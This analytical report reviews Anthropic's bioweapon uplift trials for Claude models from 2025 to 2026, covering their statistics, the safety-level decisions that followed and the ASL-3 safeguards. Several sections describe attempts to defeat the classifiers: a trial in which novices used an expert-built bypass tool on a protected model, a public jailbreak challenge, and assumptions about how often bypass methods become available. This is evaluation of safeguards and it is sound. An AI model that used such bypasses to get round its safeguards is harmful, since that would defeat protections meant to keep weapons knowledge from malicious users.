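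*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for studies of harmful uplift, recommends a sample large enough to give at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. This probability is called the study's power, and researchers commonly accept 80%. The stricter standard makes sense here because missing a real danger is usually worse than investigating a false alarm.

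The framework also warns against treating a non-significant difference as evidence of safety, because a small trial can miss a real difference. It recommends equivalence testing instead, in which researchers set limits in advance and must show that the effect falls inside them. For a rule-out trial, the upper limit is the important one. A developer would have to show that the whole plausible range, not just the best estimate, is below 2.8×.

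The closer a model is to the 2.8× threshold, the larger the trial needs to be. Suppose that the ± figures are standard deviations, and that a developer wants a 95% chance of showing that the multiple is below 2.8×, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true multiple is 1.68×, as measured for Claude Sonnet 4, about 15 people in each group would be enough. If it is 2.52×, as measured for Claude Opus 4, the developer would need roughly 300 in each group, or about 700 if the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals.

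Developers cannot realistically run a two-day trial with 600 or more participants before every release. Small trials can clear models that are far below the threshold, but a result near it calls for other evidence or stronger safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues accept that small studies can be valuable if developers state what the studies have the statistical power to detect. Anthropic acknowledged that 2.53× was too close to call but published no power calculation for either round.

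Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group, which on the standard-deviation reading accounts for about 86% of the variance in the logarithm of Claude Opus 4's multiple. Adding control participants would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than adding participants who use Claude. It would also make the multiples for both Claude 4 models more precise, because Anthropic compared them with the same control average.

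*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that most laboratory uplift studies will be too small for conventional significance tests, so researchers should weigh the numbers together with what they observe participants doing. The same argument applies to written trials. Researchers could use chat logs to tell whether Claude supplied a missing step or only tidied up what a participant had already found, which they can't learn from a confidence interval. Anthropic said that it analyses why its models fail at end-to-end tasks, including gaps in biological knowledge and weaknesses in long-term reasoning. It published no such analysis for the uplift trial, so outsiders have to rely on the averages.

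### Multiples, points and critical failures

Expressing the result as a ratio suits a threat analysis based on relative risk, but it hides how good the plans were. An improvement from 4% to 10% is 2.5×, and so is one from 40% to 100%, but the first leaves people with a poor plan and the second with a perfect one.

Participants scored 38 percentage points higher than the control group with Claude Opus 4 and 17 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4. These differences show the gain more directly than the multiples do, and they are less sensitive to the control average. If that average falls by 2.5 points, the gap for Claude Opus 4 grows by about 7%, from 38 to 40.5 points, while the multiple grows by 11%. But the differences don't show the starting level. Moving from 10% to 48% may matter much less than moving from 62% to 100%, and points on the rubric don't all represent the same amount of danger.

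The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In a sample report, McCaslin and colleagues use a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points as one of several possible warning signs, though they offer the number as an illustration, not a proposed standard. That threshold would flag Claude Opus 4 but not Claude Sonnet 4 in the May results. The two February trials both had a multiple of about 2.1×, but the threshold would barely flag the one with Anthropic's employees, who gained 30 points, and would not flag the one with outside participants, who gained 26.

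Counting critical failures comes closer to measuring whether a plan would work, but it doesn't show how serious each failure is or how easily someone could fix it. A count of plans with no critical failures would be clearer, but it was zero for every group in both rounds, so it could not distinguish between the models.

These averages also don't show how good the best individual plans were. Novices can pose a threat even if the typical novice would fail, and one unusually capable person with a model may matter more than a small improvement for everyone else. The Anthropic employee who scored 91% in February was above the 80% mark, but that mark applied to the group's average. Publishing each participant's score and the number of critical failures in their plan would show both the typical effect and the extremes, and would take only a small table for groups of 8 to 10 people.

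Even the word "uplift" can mislead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that it assumes an improvement, when a model might make people worse at a task. RAND's teams, for instance, scored slightly lower with a model than without one. The guidelines recommend naming the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead. For the May trial, that might be "the effect of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards on the graded quality of written acquisition plans, among outside contractors, compared with basic internet resources". This description is clumsier than "2.53× uplift", but it doesn't imply anything about how much more likely an attack is to succeed.

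In its September 2025 post, Anthropic described the trial without giving any multiples. It concluded that the results showed the "underlying plausibility" of a model giving a malicious non-expert better help than the internet does. That claim doesn't depend on whether the true multiple is above or below 2.8×.

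## How did the results lead to stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4?

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under ASL-2, the tier that covered all its earlier models. Three months later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Both models had uplift multiples below 2.8×, the level Anthropic considered acceptable, so the trial results alone do not explain why the company treated the models differently.

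### Who makes the decision

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests a new model and writes a report on what it can do. A separate internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, then writes a critique of the report. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the RSP, read both documents and choose the safety level. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, oversee the process.

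Anthropic also consults outside experts on the final results, but they do not have a vote, so the main check on the Frontier Red Team's judgement is a second team at Anthropic.

### February: Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays at ASL-2

The two teams discussed Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than usual because, according to Anthropic, the first results showed "complex patterns". They exchanged several rounds of criticism while they kept testing. Anthropic called this its most rigorous evaluation process to date.

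According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025), Amodei was told in a message in mid-February, days before the release, that senior members of the safety team feared the model could help people create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards.

The evidence was mixed. Two of the automated biology tests could no longer be used to rule out ASL-3 for any strong model, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the human baseline on one and Anthropic considered the other saturated. Claude Opus 4 scored 69.7% on a long virology task with 13 parts, under the most conservative scoring. This middle-range score neither ruled out ASL-3 nor counted towards ruling it in.

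The specialists who questioned the model also disagreed with one another. Some thought it made too many critical errors to get anyone through the whole process, while others pointed to notable improvements in parts of its knowledge. Overall, they concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold. It accepted that the model gave better advice on key steps than earlier models, made fewer mistakes on critical ones and could support a user through longer projects. But no participant in the acquisition trial had produced a convincing plan without critical failures, and Anthropic inferred from this that the total uplift was still limited. The trial played a large part in the February decision because the virology score was inconclusive and the saturated tests were uninformative.

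When it released the model, Anthropic warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. It said it was speeding up work on classifiers (AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers) and on monitoring. The warning made it harder for the company to treat a worse result in May as a surprise.

### May: why 2.53× was too close

In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action" and kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but had not determined that it had. It ruled out ASL-4 for both models. Specialists who tested Opus 4 against that higher threshold thought the model was still unlikely to help experts much with developing new kinds of weapon.

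Claude Opus 4's uplift multiple was 2.53×, below the 2.8× threshold. The RSP's burden of proof largely explains why the model still received stronger safeguards, because a small trial with a result just under 2.8× could not show that the model was far enough below the capability threshold.

Anthropic did not say how far below 2.8× a result had to be. On the updated rubric, it was comfortable with 1.70× for Claude Sonnet 4 but not with 2.53× for Claude Opus 4, so its margin of safety must have started between the two. In February, it had noted only that 2.1× on the original rubric was below the threshold. Without a stated margin, a less cautious company could have declared that a model with the same 2.53× result had passed. Anthropic could have prevented this by setting a limit below 2.8× for the measured result, such as 2×, before the trial.

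Anthropic also gave critical failures less weight in May. In February, it had kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2 partly because no participant produced a workable plan. Every participant in the May trial also had critical failures, but this was not enough to keep Claude Opus 4 at ASL-2. The change is defensible because a plan can improve a great deal before its last serious error disappears, so waiting for a flawless one would have delayed stronger safeguards until the danger was already present.

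Being cautious had probably also become easier. In February, Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards as still in preparation, so deciding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed them would probably have meant holding the model back. By May the safeguards were ready, and Anthropic could apply them and still release Claude Opus 4. No published evidence shows that this affected either decision, but the change of level may not purely reflect how much more dangerous the new model was.

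### The other evidence in May

In Deloitte's three-day questioning of each new model, which had no numerical threshold, Anthropic asked the specialists whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm. The company had to answer almost exactly the same question itself.

The specialists reported "substantially increased risk" from Claude Opus 4 in certain parts of the acquisition process, though the model still did poorly in other key areas. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The specialists found that Claude Sonnet 4 had improved in places, but not enough to increase harm, and that it performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

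Anthropic also gave the models two long virology tasks, which it had developed with Deloitte, SecureBio and the scientific consultancy Signature Science. Each task combined design work with writing laboratory protocols. The models worked as agents, using software tools and carrying out many steps without a person guiding each one.

The table compares the May results with the thresholds that Anthropic had set.

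| Evidence | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial | 2.8× or less is acceptable | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.5 rules out ASL-3; above 0.8 counts towards ruling it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Bioweapons quiz | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Deloitte's specialists | No fixed threshold | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm | Substantially increased risk in some areas |

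Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first virology task, the only numerical result in the table that exceeded a level Anthropic associated with ASL-3. Anthropic said only that the model's results on the two tasks had increased its concern, and did not treat the score as proof that the model had crossed the capability threshold.

That restraint was reasonable given how Anthropic calculated the scores. The first task's score was a "max of 5", which appears to be the best result from five attempts. The second was a "pass@5", which normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. Both measures suit a persistent user who can recognize a good answer, but a novice with five conflicting answers may not know which to trust.

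The scores depend on how many attempts are allowed. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, *p*, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, so a score of 0.72 corresponds to a success rate of about 22% per attempt, and 0.635 to about 18%. These rates are only illustrative, because the real task had several parts of differing difficulty. On that measure, Claude Opus 4 was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 by much less than one might expect from the acquisition trial.

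The improvement over earlier models on these tasks was mainly in the design work. Anthropic did not report a similar improvement in the laboratory protocols, which are closer to what someone would have to do by hand.

However, Anthropic would have cleared both Claude 4 models if it had relied on the bioweapons quiz alone. It gave the quiz result little weight because the grading was unreliable. For example, it reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 17 in February and 18 in May.

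Anthropic noted that both of Claude Sonnet 4's virology scores were below the rule-in threshold, but they were too high to rule out ASL-3. The case for keeping the model at ASL-2 therefore depended on the specialists and the acquisition trial.

### How much the trial contributed

Anthropic did not publish how much weight it gave each piece of evidence. The account below is an inference from how it explained its decisions and from what would probably have happened without the trial.

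For Claude Opus 4, the trial was probably supporting evidence rather than the deciding factor. Anthropic said the trial result was close enough that it could not rule out ASL-3. But its summary of why the model needed stronger safeguards emphasised the specialists' concerns, the model's performance on virus acquisition tasks and its better use of tools, and did not mention the human trial by name.

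Without the trial, Anthropic would still have had a virology score above its rule-in threshold and a warning from Deloitte's specialists. With those two results, it could hardly have shown that the model was safely below the ASL-3 threshold. Even a much lower multiple from the trial, such as 1.7×, would probably not have outweighed them.

If the virology scores had been low and the specialists unconcerned, the trial's 2.53× result might not have led to ASL-3 on its own, because it was below the published limit. Anthropic's statement about the trial suggests that it would have, but the company never had to make that decision.

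The trial may have mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, whose virology scores did not settle whether it needed stronger safeguards. Its multiple of 1.70× gave Anthropic a reason to keep the model at ASL-2, but participants had used an earlier and probably less capable version. The specialists' judgement that Claude Sonnet 4 was similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore probably a stronger reason.

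The trial was also the only one of these tests in which the users were novices. Its results suggested that novices could get a good deal of help from Claude Opus 4, which made the results of the other tests harder to dismiss.

### What Anthropic told the press

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, explained the decision to TIME on the day of the launch. In Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, he said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but when it could not rule out the risk, "we want to bias towards caution". He added that the company could return the model to ASL-2 if further tests showed the stricter safeguards were unnecessary.

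Kaplan emphasized the uplift trials more than the system card had. He said Claude Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than both Google search and earlier models. The published figures support the comparison with search better than the one with earlier models, because Anthropic had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier with different participants.

Kaplan also told Perrigo that someone might be able to use the model to try to make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The acquisition trial did not show this, because nobody in it wrote a workable plan. He was probably referring to Anthropic's unpublished threat analysis.

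He said a small chance mattered because most terrorist attacks kill tens or hundreds of people, while a pandemic can kill millions. With harm on that scale, a company can have reason to add stronger safeguards even if it thinks success is unlikely. But it does need some idea of how much the safeguards reduce the risk, which an uplift trial of the unprotected model cannot measure.

Kaplan also acknowledged the commercial pressure, saying "We really don't want to impact customers" while Anthropic was finishing the safeguards. Perrigo reported that Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion in annualised revenue, and noted that Anthropic could change its policy at will and was the only judge of whether it had complied. Anthropic changed the policy in February 2026. Purnell reported in *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* that the company would no longer delay potentially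 dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic has since described its 2025 models as less capable than the May decision might suggest. In September 2026, it published a report on people who had misused Claude. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported the company's view that its tests from the previous year had shown the older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research.

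The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reported that models such as Claude Opus 4 were not capable enough to help a skilled user with such research. This does not imply that ASL-3 was unnecessary, because its threshold concerns people with only basic technical training, who may benefit from information that a skilled researcher already has. Anthropic's 2025 decision to apply ASL-3 and its 2026 assessment of skilled users could therefore both be correct.

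### What ASL-3 added

The most visible addition was a set of real-time classifiers, separate language models that scan users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that would help with the weapons Anthropic is most worried about. Claude was still trained to refuse harmful requests, so such a request had to get past more than one barrier.

Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic had concentrated the classifiers on the worst misuses of biology, such as weapons that could cause a pandemic, and was not trying to block every misuse. A wider filter would have blocked more legitimate questions from students and researchers.

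Anthropic described several other measures in its safeguards report:

- More powerful classifiers look for misuse after a conversation has taken place, when they have more time to analyse it.
- Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for access without the real-time blocking. Anthropic checks who they are, whether they follow its policies and how well they protect information.
- Outside researchers can earn between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a general method of defeating the safeguards.
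- Contractors watch public forums and black markets for such methods and for stolen access credentials.

ASL-3 also required better protection for the model's weights. Perrigo reported that Anthropic considered itself vulnerable to attacks by governments even with the new security.

Anthropic took the RSP's requirement of robustness to persistent misuse to mean that its safeguards must put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It rejected a stricter reading under which the safeguards would have to work every time, arguing that the drawbacks would be out of proportion to the benefits.

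In early testing, Anthropic repeated its biology-related safety tests with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on, and the safeguards blocked every harmful answer that Claude Opus 4 had previously given. The model's rate of harmless responses across all topics rose only slightly, from 98.43% to 98.76%, because it already refused nearly all of the requests and most of them had nothing to do with biology.

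Anthropic also tested the classifiers on material from an internal uplift trial about planning an attack. The classifiers blocked 100% of it. A case counted as blocked if they stopped either the request or the answer. They also blocked 72.3% of the questions in SecureBio's virology test and 64.6% of those in WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to dangerous weapons. Anthropic did not expect to block every question in these two tests, because both exclude the most hazardous ones.

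The 100% figure shows that the classifiers recognised the kind of conversation that worried Anthropic. It is weaker evidence that they would catch a determined attacker. If participants in that trial had an unrestricted model, as the assisted groups did in the acquisition trials, they had no reason to disguise their questions.

A public challenge gave a better idea of how well the safeguards would resist people trying to defeat them. Of the 339 people who got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight questions, only four got past them on all eight. Those four each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. But the questions were not about biology. The classifiers in the released product were also smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to defeat.

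Anthropic's argument for the safeguards also depended on how long an attacker would need help. Anthropic assumed a novice would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months. It expected effective public methods for defeating the safeguards to be available on no more than one day in five to ten, and the gaps would interrupt a long project.

The acquisition trial casts some doubt on this assumption. Its participants had Claude for two days at most, and those with Claude Opus 4 still wrote much better plans than the control group. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without further help. It provisionally left this possibility out of its main analysis because it thought someone with a project lasting weeks or months would benefit much more from continuing advice. That may well be true, since real problems tend to appear once the work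 begins. But the trial measured short-term help, and the safeguards report offers less assurance against that.

Safeguards also have to cover every place where people use a model. Anthropic undertook to check for gaps between its products and later found a large one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had left its bioweapon classifiers off in exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Test results for the classifiers are irrelevant to conversations they don't screen, though this gap does not show that any contractor sought dangerous information.

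### A trial of the safeguards themselves

In its safeguards report, Anthropic also described a trial that measured how much of an unprotected model's help a user could still get from a protected model if they had a known way around its safeguards.

Anthropic divided 24 novices into three groups of eight:

- The control group had only internet search tools.
- The helpful-only group had a model without safeguards.
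- The safeguarded group had a protected model, along with a tool that applied a bypass developed by an expert tester.

Participants had up to 16 hours, spread over two to three days, to write a detailed plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. People with extensive biosecurity experience marked the plans against a rubric they prepared in advance.

Anthropic hypothesized that if the bypass failed to recover the important details, the safeguarded group would do noticeably worse than the helpful-only group. As predicted, the helpful-only group scored significantly higher than both of the others, and the safeguarded group did no better than people who had only the internet.

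Anthropic confirmed that participants could use the bypass tool to get relevant answers from the protected model, but the answers were apparently not good enough to improve the plans. Counting how often the model refused would have recorded each of those answers as a failure of the safeguards, without showing how little the answers helped.

Anthropic gave the safeguarded group three days and the other groups two, because technical problems at the start made it hard for the safeguarded group to use the model and the bypass tool. If the extra day helped, the result is stronger, since the safeguarded group still did worse than the helpful-only group. But the problems may also have taken up participants' time or made them give up on the tool. Anthropic worked with anyone who reported an error, though some participants may have struggled without saying so.

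The evidence that the safeguarded group did no better than the control group is weaker than the evidence that it did worse than the helpful-only group. If the ± figures from May are standard deviations and scores varied by about that much, the trial had roughly a 70% chance of detecting a gain of 17 percentage points, the gain participants got from Claude Sonnet 4. The safeguarded model could therefore have provided some uplift that the trial didn't detect.

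The trial also used only one bypass. Anthropic warned that other methods might preserve more of the model's ability and labelled the results preliminary. An attacker would look for the method that worked best, so a stronger test would give each group a different bypass and judge the safeguards by the group that did best.

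## What did the trial with PhD-level experts find for Claude Opus 4.5?

In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 under ASL-3, the same tier as Claude Opus 4. To help judge whether the new model needed ASL-4, it ran a trial with people who had PhD-level training. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important sign of growing capability.

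### From novices to trained biologists

Anthropic had decided to use ASL-3 safeguards anyway, so another novice trial like those of early 2025 could hardly have changed its decision. It was still unclear whether a model could substantially help a state weapons programme. Anthropic described the ASL-4 threshold as the ability to raise a second-tier state programme to the sophistication and success of a first-tier one.

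The ASL-3 biology tests for Claude Opus 4.5 all tested the model alone, and the only human uplift trial was an ASL-4 test. This was a sensible use of a limited testing budget, but it means nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude Opus 4.5 would help novices more than Claude Opus 4 did. That affects how much harm could follow if someone got past the ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic had released three other models since May. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports only automated tests and no human uplift trials. The RSP required full testing only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition.

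There was probably no human trial for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 either. The table of contents of the Sonnet 4.5 system card lists six biology tests, none of them an uplift trial, and that of the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* lists only automated tests. The expert trial Anthropic published in November compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for comparison on other biology tests.

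### The task and the warning signs

Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric. Participants had to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a challenging virus. As in the novice trials, they did no laboratory work, and the assisted group used a helpful-only model. The protocol covered the laboratory work in much more detail than an acquisition plan, so the experts' scores are not comparable with the novices' scores.

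When Anthropic repeated the trial in 2026, it described the participants as PhD-level biologists without expertise in bioweapons or defence, so the word "expert" needs some qualification. Anthropic also published details of the 2025 trial that it had left out of the text at the time. Ten people had access to Claude Opus 4.5, eleven were in the control group, and everyone had 16 hours.

The rubric includes 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic registered two warning signs before the trial, and either would have counted as an important signal of increasing capability:

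- an uplift multiple above 2×;
- an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures (25% of 18) in the assisted group.

Anthropic called these levels highly conservative. A single critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, so a group averaging four would still be some way from a workable one. A good written protocol may be a poor predictor of how someone would perform in the lab. Anthropic also said it might change the levels as it learned more. That is reasonable for a new test, but it weakens the main benefit of registering them in advance.

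### Missing 2× by a hundredth

The table gives the published results and the control averages they imply. Anthropic did not state these averages in its text, but each can be calculated by dividing the assisted score by its multiple of the control average.

| Model | Assisted group's average (out of 1) | Uplift multiple | Implied control average | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
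| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.403 | 1.32× | 0.305 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82× | 0.274 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97× | 0.339 | 5.8 |

The group assisted by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's average. The control average was therefore about 0.339, and the assisted group fell about 0.01 short of double that (0.678). Rounding in the published multiple could change this gap by only about 0.002.

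A gap of 0.01 is small in a group of ten. The assisted group would have reached 2× if one participant's protocol had scored ten percentage points higher, or if one person in the control group had scored about six percentage points lower. On the 96-point rubric that Anthropic described in 2026, the gap is roughly one point per person.

Anthropic published no margin of error for the 1.97× multiple in its text. If individual scores varied about as much as in the May novice trial (a standard deviation of 13 percentage points), the 95% interval would be roughly 1.5× to 2.5×. This is only a rough guide because the standard deviation comes from a different task, but a trial of 21 people could not distinguish 1.97× from 2× with any plausible spread of scores. The trial is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 helped trained biologists, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the true multiple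 was above or below 2×.

The model fell short of the other warning sign by a clearer margin. The ten participants averaged 5.8 critical failures, 1.3 above the threshold, so they would have needed about 13 fewer in total to meet it.

### Four days against two

Participants in the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, with or without the model, had four days to finish, while those in the Claude Opus 4 trial had two. Anthropic attributed the higher control average in the later trial to the extra time and warned that it could also explain some of the difference between the models. It therefore compared each model only with the control group from its own trial.

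That adjustment makes a large difference. The score for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2.44 times the control average from the Claude Opus 4 trial, far above the warning level, but that comparison is unfair because only one group had the extra days.

The adjustment also makes the newer model's advance look smaller. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the average score rose by 17 percentage points in the assisted group and by 6.5 points in the control group, which had no help from Claude. The multiple increased by only 8%, from 1.82× to 1.97×. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 was "meaningfully more helpful" than earlier models and led to substantially higher scores. The scores were substantially higher, but the multiples alone only weakly support the claim about helpfulness.

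Using separate control groups does not fully solve the problem, because extra days may not help the Claude and control groups equally. Participants in the later trial worked for 16 hours over four days, so those with Claude had more nights to think over its answers and come back with better questions. Anthropic did not give the working hours for the Claude Opus 4 trial, but if its two days were ordinary working days, participants in both trials had the same 16 hours, spread differently.

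Some of the rise in the control average may also have been chance, since small groups of biologists evidently vary a good deal. The implied control averages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 differ by three points, about half the difference that Anthropic attributed to the extra days.

Critical failures fell from 8.36 to 5.8 between the two assisted groups, but those groups had different deadlines. Anthropic's text does not give the number of critical failures in either control group, so readers cannot tell how much of the drop came from the longer deadline.

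### Why Anthropic still ruled out ASL-4

In May, Anthropic treated 2.53× as too close to its 2.8× limit and applied the stricter safeguards. In November, the result was even closer to the stated level, but the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.5 had not crossed the ASL-4 threshold.

The 2.8× level was a limit on acceptable risk, whereas 2× in the expert trial was a warning sign. The remaining errors also mattered more in this trial. Anthropic stressed that participants' protocols still contained critical errors that made them unworkable. A protocol with nearly six such errors is far from the work of a first-tier state programme, which is a stronger argument than the result falling a hundredth short of the threshold.

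The trial is not conclusive, because it shows what one biologist working alone can write with Claude in 16 hours, while a state programme would have a team that could test a protocol and correct its errors over months. Anthropic had to guess how the trial's results relate to what such a programme could achieve.

The other evidence was mixed. On six short computational biology tasks, the model passed the lower threshold on three, the same three that earlier models had passed. It beat people with relevant PhDs on a set of routine data-analysis problems, scoring 0.732 against their 0.623. Anthropic thought this margin was too small to mean that the model would greatly speed up research.

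The most worrying result came from one specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity, who spent two days questioning the model about weapons ideas and design. Unlike its predecessors, Claude Opus 4.5 produced some creative ideas that the specialist judged credible, and it made fewer critical errors when an expert questioned it closely. Anthropic called this a "preliminary early warning sign" and promised more testing. One person's judgement is weak evidence, but this trial covered new kinds of weapon, which the protocol trial did not test because its task involved a known virus.

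Anthropic said it had ruled out ASL-4 less clearly than it would have liked. It attributed much of the uncertainty to its limited understanding of state programmes, which was partly due to a lack of access to the relevant information. It expected that clear rule-outs might soon become impossible. Yet in the same system card, it described current models as "significantly far away" from the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with those statements. In the card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote only that current models were "short of" the threshold.

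The RSP put the burden of proof on Anthropic, and it seems to have applied that rule less strictly in November than in May. Ruling out ASL-4 was still reasonable given the evidence, but the case for doing so relied on expert judgement about a threat that Anthropic said it did not fully understand.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the revised warning level

Anthropic repeated the protocol trial for Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. This time participants had three days. The ten who used the new model averaged a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures, which was worse than the results of those who had used Claude Opus 4.5.

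The decline is surprising because Claude Opus 4.6 did better on most automated biology tests. It passed the lower threshold on all six computational tasks, while its predecessor had passed three. The shorter deadline or chance may have contributed. The model may also have become better at solving problems by itself without becoming more useful to the person asking. The trial was too small to separate these explanations. This is awkward because Anthropic said most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out ASL-4, so it relied mainly on uplift trials and expert questioning.

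The company also changed the warning level from an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the assisted group to fewer than 1.8, or 10% of the possible 18. Anthropic said that further analysis and consultation with experts had shown that the lower number better represented the obstacles people face when they move from paper to the laboratory. It did not mention the 2× level when explaining the change.

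If the 18 critical failures were equally likely and independent, a writer averaging 4.5 of them would avoid each one 75% of the time, and only about one protocol in 180 would be free of them (0.75¹⁸). With an average of 1.8, about one in seven would be (0.9¹⁸). Real errors tend to cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative. They support Anthropic's view that an average of 4.5 was far from success, but they also show that the new level gives much less advance warning, because some users may already be writing workable protocols by the time a model reaches it.

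The change made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6, whose 6.6 critical failures were above both levels. It mattered for the next model.

Anthropic also restated the results for Claude Opus 4.5, and its account of the trial does not explain why. The average score fell from 0.668 to 0.61, and the number of critical failures fell from 5.8 to 5.6. Rounding cannot explain these changes. The lower score makes the protocols look worse, while the drop in critical failures makes them look slightly better. The figures for Claude Opus 4 changed only by rounding, so Anthropic apparently did not regrade every old protocol.

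| Model | People with the model | Days allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not stated | 2 | 0.498 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.668, later 0.61 | 5.8, later 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | Shown only in a chart | 4.3 |

The restated score is 0.058 lower than the original, a drop nearly six times the amount by which Claude Opus 4.5 had fallen short of twice the control average. If the control average stayed at 0.339, the multiple would be 1.80×, about the same as for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not publish a revised multiple, and the control average may also have changed.

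A second trial was more relevant to novel weapons. Twenty molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows. Some had Claude, and the others had only the internet. Several experts marked each report. The group with Claude scored about twice as high as the internet-only group, with no significant difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

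Anthropic had decided in advance that a result would be worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The second condition avoids relying on an average alone, although what counts as "fully succeeding" depends heavily on the graders' judgment. The graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to work.

### CB-1 and CB-2 replace the ASL thresholds

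Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its RSP in February 2026 and stopped using AI Safety Levels as names for capability thresholds. It kept the term for groups of safeguards, so it could still say that a model had ASL-3 protections. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic now uses two thresholds:

- **CB-1** concerns known weapons. Like the old ASL-3 threshold, it covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, but it specifies weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
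- **CB-2** concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

CB-2 differs more from the ASL-4 threshold, which a model could have crossed by greatly accelerating a state's existing work. CB-2 requires a novel weapon, whether or not a state is involved.

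Anthropic also began to publish regular assessments of the combined risk from all its models, taking safeguards into account. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons higher even though it thought Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help much with them. The safeguards explain at least part of the difference, because the company listed classifiers and vetting as protections against known weapons but only continued monitoring of capabilities for novel ones.

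### Claude Mythos Preview passes the 2025 warning level

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview was the first to apply Anthropic's new thresholds. Anthropic limited the model to a small number of partners in spring 2026 because of its hacking ability. In the protocol trial, the twelve participants with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures. This would have been an important signal under the rule Anthropic registered for Claude Opus 4.5, which required fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Anthropic compared the result only with the newer threshold of 1.8.

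Claude Mythos Preview may also have passed the other 2025 warning level. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card, gives the control group's average as 0.27, apparently read from a chart. If that is right, Claude Opus 4.6's score of 0.52 was about 1.9 times the control average. People with Claude Mythos Preview wrote better protocols than those with Claude Opus 4.6, so their multiple would have been higher, probably near or above 2×. But the control group had only six people, so this multiple would be even less certain than the one for Claude Opus 4.5.

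No participant produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical failures, the same number as the best one written with Claude Opus 4.6, and all but two participants had at least four. The improvement was therefore mostly in the typical protocol, not the best one.

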